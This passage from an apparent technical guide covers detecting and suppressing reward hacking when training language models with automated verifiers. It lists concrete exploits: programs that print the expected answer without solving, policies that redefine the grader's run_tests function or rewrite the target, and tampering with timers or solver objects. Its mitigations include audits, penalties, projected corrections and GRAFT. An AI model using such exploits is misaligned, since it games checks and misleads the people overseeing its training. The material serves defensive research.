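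A simple search using only the rewards found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic runs. The search chose from a fixed set of answer templates and did not involve a language model, so a language model in training could take much longer.

For a solver harness, a trainer can start with a correct program and break it in one way at a time. These are some programs to try on the golf-cart problem:

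| Program | Result | Weakness if it earns the answer reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omits the 60% limit | 20 | The comparison with 29 doesn't work |
| Omits the whole-number requirement | 28.57 | The tolerance is too loose |
| Uses a limit of 64% | 29 | The harness checks only one value |
| Prints the required sentence with 29 and never calls the solver | 29 | The harness trusts printed text |
| Prints the sentence 100 times, with every number from 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 | The harness accepts any matching number |
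| Minimizes z subject to z ≥ 29 | 29 | Any solver run counts as a formulation |
| Requires x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0, on a problem whose reference answer is "infeasible" | Infeasible | The harness compares only the status |

The trainer should repeat the tests on a few dozen problems, because a missing constraint changes the objective value on only some problems. The tests should also include correct programs written in unusual ways, such as with an extra variable for the total number of carts. Otherwise a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

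The trainer can also use pairs of test answers to measure the verifier's selection error, as Arunkumar and colleagues did. They recommend checking whether the verifier tends to overrate or underrate answers, and choosing one that underrates them if no accurate verifier is available. The trainer can then do a short pilot run to count the groups that contain different rewards, because the policy learns only from those groups.

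Answers sampled from the untrained policy can show which problems need repair. The audit in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also worked for the study's other two models, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. Zhang recommends repairing the worst test suites to make the reward easier to trust, but doesn't expect the repairs to produce a stronger model.

### Keeping the answers and the scoring code out of reach

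A policy can easily exploit a test that it can change. In one set of LeetCode programming problems, the grader runs a function named "run_tests", and the policy can supply its own version. In Countdown-Code, the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. The answer includes a copy of the target, so the policy can write any expression and change the target to match. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both tasks to study how to stop hacking that has already begun.

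An optimization program that contains its own data has the same weakness as Countdown-Code. A safer harness would work like this:

1. It supplies the data in a read-only file.
2. It runs the policy's program in a sandbox without network access, the reference answers or the scoring code.
3. It has the program export its formulation as an LP file.
4. After the program has stopped, it solves the LP file in a separate process and compares the result with the reference answer.

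A program could tamper with the solver object in its own process, much as some GPU submissions altered the timer, but that wouldn't affect the separate solver run. This run adds a second solve for every rollout that solves its own formulation.

### What to log during training

A single reward curve combines changes that mean different things. With SIRL's first-stage reward, for example, the average can rise because more programs run, even if no more of them are correct. A useful log would record at least:

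- The share of answers that pass each part of the reward: format, execution, solver status and objective value.
- The share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward.
- The share of runs with each solver status, including time limits.
- The number of variables and constraints in accepted formulations, and the share of accepted programs that never call the solver.
- The length of answers, and the share that hit the length limit.

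The log should include whatever the verifier doesn't check. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a policy against a verifier that ignored padding, the number of features the policy cited left the normal range within the first third of training. The word count looked unremarkable, so logging length alone would not have revealed the exploit. Length is still worth logging, however. Li and colleagues based their decisions on measures of hacking and correctness during training, which didn't show that answers were getting longer. After one run, 23.4% of answers to new problems contained no readable result, almost always because they had reached the length limit.

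It is also worth counting attempts to exploit the verifier, including those that don't produce a wrong answer. In the LeetCode run without audits, 98.3% of answers near the end of training defined their own tests, but only 53.4% were accepted errors. Most of the others also solved the problem. Three runs with random audits, which failed to stop the hacking, showed how easy problems can hide this habit:

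| New LeetCode problems | Answers that defined their own tests | Accepted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest third | 98.6% | 1.9% |
| Hardest third | 94.0% | 31.8% |

A low reward can be misleading too. In one of the outdated-policy runs by Arunkumar and colleagues, the training reward ended at only 0.619, although the true score had risen to 0.875.

The best protection is a second, stronger check whose results are logged but kept out of the reward, since otherwise the policy would learn to satisfy it too. For the golf carts, this check could rerun accepted programs with 82 and 160 guests. If the pass rate on the main verifier rises while the pass rate on the second check stays flat or falls, the trainer should stop and read some of the answers. If the trainer uses the second check to choose among checkpoints, the final evaluation needs yet another check, because the chosen checkpoint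 may be the one that happens to exploit the second check's mistakes.

### How many accepted answers to check

If the second check is a person, it can cover only a small sample. For n answers drawn at random from those the verifier accepted,

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − hacked share)ⁿ

If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one wrong answer.

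| Hacked share | Chance of finding an error in 60 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 2% | 70.2% | 149 |
| 1% | 45.3% | 299 |

Finding no errors in 60 accepted answers supports only an upper bound of about 5% on the share that are hacked, at 95% confidence. If the verifier accepts 200 rollouts per update, training could still be reinforcing ten wrong answers each time.

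The calculation assumes that the reviewer never misses an error. The language-model review in Opt-Verifier found only 67% of constraint errors. At that detection rate, if 5% of answers are hacked, the chance of finding an error falls from 95% to 87%, and restoring it to 95% requires reviewing about 90 answers.

The sampled answers should come from different problems, because rollouts for the same problem often share a mistake. The trainer also needs to draw a new sample at regular intervals, since an exploit can appear late. In the train puzzles, almost no exploitation was visible before step 250.

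A sample of 60 answers can reveal a problem but is too small to track its growth. Finding three hacked answers in 60 is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 14%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 430 answers at each point. An automatic check is more practical at that scale, with people reviewing a sample of its verdicts.

### Repairing the verifier and retraining

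Once an audit finds an exploit, the trainer can run the second, stronger check on saved rollouts to see when the exploit began. The trainer can then repair the verifier, add the exploit to the fuzzing tests, and restart from a checkpoint that predates it. This approach is probably the best option when the stronger check takes milliseconds, as rerunning a small optimization problem does. It discards the training done since that checkpoint and fixes only the flaw the trainer found.

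Continuing from the latest checkpoint with a repaired verifier is less reliable. Li and colleagues started from a LeetCode policy whose answers were wrong but accepted 24% of the time. They then continued training, checking every accepted answer and giving the wrong ones the ordinary reward for failure. After about 40 more steps, the rate had fallen to 21.1% in one run, 8.4% in another and 1.4% in a third.

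The group-relative advantage explains part of this. In these experiments, an accepted answer earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose a group contains four hacks and 12 failures. A repaired verifier gives all 16 answers 0.5, so every advantage is zero. If each hack instead earns −2.5, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, each original advantage keeps its size but changes sign, and training pushes the policy away from the hacks. With this penalty, accepted errors disappeared in all three runs.

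When it was impractical to run the stronger check on every accepted answer, Li and colleagues started with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers, because a hack gets the largest advantage when few other rollouts in its group pass. Checking a third of accepted answers in this order, with the same penalty, reduced accepted errors to at most 0.16%. Checking groups in random order left accepted errors at 36–52% and used almost twice as many checks. Starting with the groups with the fewest accepted answers still failed when they checked only a tenth of accepted answers.

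A trainer can estimate in advance whether a planned set of checks and penalties will suppress hacking. Li and colleagues sampled answers to about 1,000 prompts from the starting policy, applied the planned checks and penalties, and added up the advantages of all the hacks. A negative total predicts that training will suppress hacking. The sign of the total correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs.

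The experiments covered two tasks and models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, ran for only 40 steps each, and used a stronger check that was assumed to be reliable. With a less reliable check, a correct answer that was wrongly flagged would get a penalty of −2.5 and be treated as worse than a failure. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalizing detected hacks can also teach a policy hacks that the detector misses.

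### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues leave the verifier's reward unchanged and add a correction to each update. The correction uses two directions in the space of the model's parameters. The share of accepted answers rises fastest along g, and the share of accepted errors rises fastest along h. The trainer estimates g from the verifier's verdicts and h by auditing some of the accepted answers. If the audit covers a quarter of them, each error found counts four times in the estimate of h.

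Moving directly against h reduces accepted errors but may also reduce correct answers, because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of h that points along g:

correction = −strength × [h − (g·h ÷ |g|²) × g]

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 1). Subtracting the part of h along g, which is (1, 0), leaves (0, 1), so the correction lowers the second parameter. A small step in this direction doesn't change the acceptance rate, but it makes accepted errors less common. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, correct answers must become more common by the same amount.

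To test the method, Moya and colleagues had a model with 0.5 billion parameters replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a given rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and an error earlier on, so copying the hint earned full reward. Training lasted 20 rounds, with 320 rollouts in total:

| Training | Average number of audited answers | Accepted | Correct |
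| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | — | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With the correction, all accepted answers audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With the correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Seventy-two audits is a manageable number, but the task was very simple and had only one obvious exploit. The projection also helped less than these results might suggest, since subtracting h without it still led to 98.4% correct answers with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the auditing. The projection did raise accuracy faster, to 85.0% after five rounds compared with 65.6% without it.

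The correction did badly when Li and colleagues tested it independently on Countdown-Code with a 3-billion-parameter model. The original rule ruined the policy within one step, so they adapted the projection to their optimizer. Accepted errors still rose from 25% to 64.8%, while the version without projection ended at 15.2%. Checking the groups with the fewest accepted answers and penalizing the hacks left 0.08% and used 1,403 audits, compared with 2,006 for the projected correction. This was a single run of an adapted method, so it doesn't refute the original result. But the theory guarantees success only if the correction stays strong enough throughout training to outweigh a reward that keeps reinforcing hacks.

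### GRAFT

Both of these corrections are meant to stop the policy from learning the exploit. GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning) lets the policy learn it in a part of the network that the trainer later removes. Ward and colleagues add two sets of new neurons, called the *retain* and *forget* adapters, to a frozen model. Both are active while the model generates answers to the training task. If a detector flags an answer as a hack, the update changes only the forget adapter. Other answers update both. Some additional training uses only the retain adapter, on a task with no exploit. The trainer deletes the forget adapter at the end.

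The detector never changes the reward, so training doesn't reward the policy for evading it. Suppose a detector for the golf-cart problem catches programs that print 29 without calling the solver, but misses programs that give the solver "minimize z, subject to z ≥ 29". Printing 29 still earns full reward during training, so there is little pressure on the policy to find the other trick. Ward and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their main result.

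In that experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Countdown-Code with a detector that recognized only one of three kinds of hack. Before they deleted the forget adapter, up to 38% of answers used the detectable hack. Afterwards, hacking of every kind was close to zero. On a version of the task without the exploits, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. When the researchers let every answer update both adapters and then deleted the forget adapter, about 22% of answers were still hacks, so removing the hacks depended on controlling which answers updated which adapter.

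GRAFT has to be in place before the policy learns the exploit. A trainer who discovers hacking midway would need to restart from an earlier checkpoint, and deleting the new neurons can't remove behavior the frozen model already had. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is deleted. If the policy produces only hacks, it has no correct answers to learn from. The method can also fail if undetected hacks have little in common with detected ones.

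In their reinforcement learning experiments, Ward and colleagues used simple rule-based detectors and single-turn tasks, and chose settings where penalties were known to fail. Nobody has yet tested GRAFT with an optimization solver. A detector could easily catch printed constants and contradictory constraints in that setting, but a formulation that uses 64% in place of 60% looks like an ordinary correct answer and would update both adapters.
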